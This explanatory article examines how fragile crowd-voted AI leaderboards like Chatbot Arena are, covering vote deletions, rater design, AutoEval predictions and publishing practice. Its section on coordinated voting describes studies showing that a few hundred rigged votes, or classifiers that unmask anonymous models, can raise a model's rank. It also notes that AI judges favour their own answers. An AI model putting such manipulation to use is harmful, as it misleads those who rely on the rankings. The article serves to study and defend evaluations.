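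The ranking from MT-bench was much harder to change. MT-bench has 80 fixed questions, and 58 expert-level raters, mostly graduate students, compared the answers of six models. Huang and colleagues had to delete 92 of its 3,355 votes to move Claude-v1 past GPT-4. They suggest that expert raters and carefully designed questions are likely reasons. However, they also tested rankings in which an AI judge had replaced the people:

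| Dataset | Votes deleted to change first place, human raters | Votes deleted to change first place, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 (0.003%) | 9 of 49,938 (0.018%) |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 (2.74%) | 40 of 2,400 (1.67%) |

Switching judges changed the percentage by a factor of about five on Chatbot Arena and less than two on MT-bench. The percentage differed far more between the two datasets, whoever judged, which suggests that the questions and models mattered more than the raters. To separate these causes, experts would have to judge a sample of Arena's prompts, or ordinary visitors would have to judge MT-bench.

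Sports rankings can also be fragile. Deleting 17 of 109,892 basketball games was enough to change the top team in the NBA, even though raters' opinions don't decide who wins a game. These fragile rankings all have a close contest at the top. When Huang and colleagues removed all the second-placed model's matchups from the Arena data, they had to delete 38 votes instead of two to change the leader. Removing the second- to fifth-placed models raised that number to 63.

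Random deletions are much less likely to change the leader than carefully chosen ones. When the researchers deleted 1% of the Arena votes at random, about 575 votes, the leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials. When they deleted 0.1%, it kept first place in 97% of trials. They also tested rankings that treat systems with overlapping intervals as tied. In those rankings, changing which systems shared first place in the Arena data took 29 deletions, still only about 0.05% of the votes.

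Robustness to deleted votes doesn't measure whether the crowd was right. If 1,000 votes split 501 to 499, deleting three from the majority reverses the result, whereas a split of 900 to 100 takes 801 deletions. But the 900 voters might share a misconception or have copied each other, so the result could be robust and still wrong. The order of two equally good systems would be fragile even if every voter were an expert. The study is good evidence that a narrow lead is a poor guide to which system is better, but it isn't evidence that crowds judge answers badly.

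### More items or more raters

With a fixed number of votes, an organisation can collect one vote on each of many prompts or several votes on each of fewer prompts. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, studied this choice. The researchers simulated ratings based on real datasets of labels, such as whether a comment was toxic, then compared two AI models against those ratings. The simulator made one model worse than the other, and the researchers looked for the fewest ratings needed to detect the difference.

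The best design depended on how they scored the models. One measure was how often a model's label matched the majority label. Another was total variation, which compares the full spread of responses. For instance, if raters split 60–40 and a model's responses split 50–50, the total variation is 0.1. For each measure, this table gives the smallest budget that showed a significant difference and the best number of raters per item at that budget:

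| Dataset | Matching the majority label | Matching the spread of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 rater per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness across cultures | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Job tweets, five categories | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
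| Job tweets, twelve categories | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that developers often need more than ten. The table shows that this advice applies mainly to developers who want to measure the range of opinion. One or two raters per item were usually best for matching a majority label.

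Some of the designs would also be unwise in practice. Collecting 500 ratings with 80 raters per item covers only six conversations, and a design with 240 raters per item covers a single tweet. That may be enough to detect a simulated difference, but one real system can be better than another at code and worse at medical advice, so a ranking based on six prompts would depend heavily on which prompts were chosen. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't validate their results on newly collected data.

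For ranking systems by average win rate, a short calculation favours more items. Let B be the total number of independent votes, K the number of votes per prompt, v the variance between prompts in X's share, and w the average variance between votes on the same prompt. The variance of X's estimated win rate is

$$\frac{K\,v + w}{B}$$

For a fixed total number of votes, the standard error of a system's win rate is smallest when each prompt gets one vote. Suppose 80% of voters prefer system X on half of all prompts and 40% prefer it on the other half. With one vote on each of 1,000 prompts, the standard error of X's win rate is 1.5 percentage points. With ten votes on each of 100 prompts, it is 2.4 points. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that rating each item once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many items twice.

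But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item could make comparisons more reproducible. These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. One vote per prompt is efficient for estimating an overall win rate, but it can't show whether people disagree on a prompt or whether most voters got it wrong. A ranking organisation could use most of its votes on new prompts and set aside a small sample for repeated judgements.

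### Whether the ranking influences later votes

Arena hides the systems' names, but a published ranking could still affect votes if people recognise a system by its style. Suppose two systems are equally good, but 3% of voters recognise the higher-ranked one and vote for it because of its rank. Its share of the vote rises from 50% to 51.5%, which puts it about ten rating points ahead. If 10% of voters do this, the lead is about 35 points.

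*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that an attacker can train a classifier to identify which model wrote an anonymous answer. Ordinary voters don't have such a tool, though some may know a system's style from using it every day.

A system's popularity might also change who votes and what they ask. Suppose system X wins 60% of its comparisons on coding and 45% on everything else. If 30% of prompts are about coding, X wins 49.5% overall. If its high rank attracts programmers until half the prompts are about coding, X wins 52.5%, even though no system has improved and no voter has changed their mind.

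There seems to be no direct evidence on whether either effect occurs or how large it is. The music-market experiment showed that rankings can change people's choices, but its visitors could see which song each rank belonged to, while Arena voters would have to guess which model wrote each response.

In April 2026, Arena released the full history of its rankings, which allows a partial test of whether seeing the rankings influences votes. Researchers with dated votes could compare systems that narrowly took first place with those that narrowly missed it, and check whether the winners did better afterwards on the same kinds of prompts. A stronger test would randomly show the ranking to some visitors before they vote and hide it from others.

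### Coordinated voting

Voters can coordinate to change a close ranking. A model that leads another by 12 points is only about 350 votes ahead in 10,000 head-to-head votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested such attacks offline, using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, and found that a few hundred new votes could raise a model's rank. Because the Bradley–Terry formula links all the scores, votes on comparisons between other models could also help.

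These experiments show that manipulation is feasible, but not that anyone has done it. Companies have a motive because they use rankings to market their models. So do people who bet on Arena scores, although the market that Struct lists had only about $11,000 in trades.

Possible defences include requiring accounts, limiting how often people can vote and looking for suspicious voting patterns. The vote-rigging study tested several defences and concluded that the site needed stronger ones. Safety depends on the number of genuine votes on the systems in question, rather than on the site's total. A newly released system starts with no votes, even though Arena says it has collected more than 82 million overall.

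### Predicting votes before people cast them

On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which estimates a new system's score before enough people have voted. As Arena describes it, the method uses a reward model trained on millions of past votes. Arena takes real prompts and answers from its site and has the new system answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers, and Arena converts the difference between the scores into a predicted vote, expressed as a probability. It then combines these with human votes on the other systems and fits the usual ranking. This takes less than an hour, and the site labels the score "AutoEval" until enough people have voted.

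To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and predicted the scores of systems released later. The predictions had a rank correlation above 0.98 with scores from live votes. AutoEval picked the better of two systems more than 90% of the time when the gap was above 10 points, and every time when it was above 15.

A rank correlation mostly reflects large differences between strong and weak systems, so it can be high even when similar systems are in the wrong order. If a prediction for 40 systems swapped first with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list, the usual rank correlation (Spearman's) would still be 0.996. Arena says that live votes can't distinguish systems within five points of each other.

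Arena's test counted a system as better if voters preferred it. If 55% of voters prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious correct one, a perfect reward model will predict 55%. One person's mis-click has little effect on AutoEval because its model is trained on millions of votes. But AutoEval will repeat mistakes that voters consistently make, and a close match with later votes doesn't rule them out, because later voters may make the same mistakes.

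A reward model trained on votes can also introduce its own errors. Arena says preferences change over time and differences between systems become subtler as systems improve. A model trained on old votes may therefore misjudge a new style of answer. Developers who learn what the model rewards could also tune their systems to it, as they can with human voters. General-purpose AI judges aren't an obvious improvement. Arena found that its reward model predicted human preferences 8–10% more accurately than they did, and reports that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people do.

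Predicted scores are most useful for deciding which systems to test fully. A site that uses them should keep human votes separate so readers can see whether the predictions were right. It should also check whether publishing a prediction changes later votes.

### What a ranking should publish

Publishers of rankings should record, for each vote, whether the voter could see the systems' names, scores, or other people's choices, and whether an answer revealed its system's name. They should also state which scores include predicted votes.

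The intervals should allow for the fact that one person may cast many votes. Huang and colleagues point out that bootstrap intervals assume votes are independent draws. Suppose 100 people each cast ten votes comparing two systems, and the correlation between one person's votes is 0.1. Their 1,000 votes carry as much information as about 526 independent votes, so the interval should be 38% wider than one that treats every vote as independent.

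An organisation can account for this by resampling voters, each with all their votes, instead of individual votes. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) used a bootstrap that models differences between raters. It found that apparent differences between systems became less significant and that studies needed more ratings. The method requires an anonymous identifier for each voter, which public datasets often omit. Even a correct confidence interval does not account for bias that all voters share.

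Detecting a shared bias in a ranking requires a random sample of comparisons that experts have checked. The closest thing on Arena is its factuality ranking, launched in July 2026. Arena labelled more than two million claims for accuracy, in about 130,000 text comparisons and 40,000 comparisons of systems that search the web. The labels have a default weight of 25% in a combined score, and voters' preferences make up the rest. Readers have to switch this ranking on, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026). The labels could also show how often voters chose the answer with more false claims, which the combined score does not show.

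The organisation should publish how often the experts disagreed with the crowd and in which direction. Suppose X gets 51.7% of the votes against Y, and experts would reverse 20% of all the votes. If 10% would move from X to Y and 10% from Y to X, X stays ahead. If 12% would move from X to Y and only 8% the other way, X's share falls to 47.7% and Y should be first. Experts would need to check at least 480 comparisons between the two systems to tell these cases apart, so the organisation should start with the closest contests at the top of the ranking.
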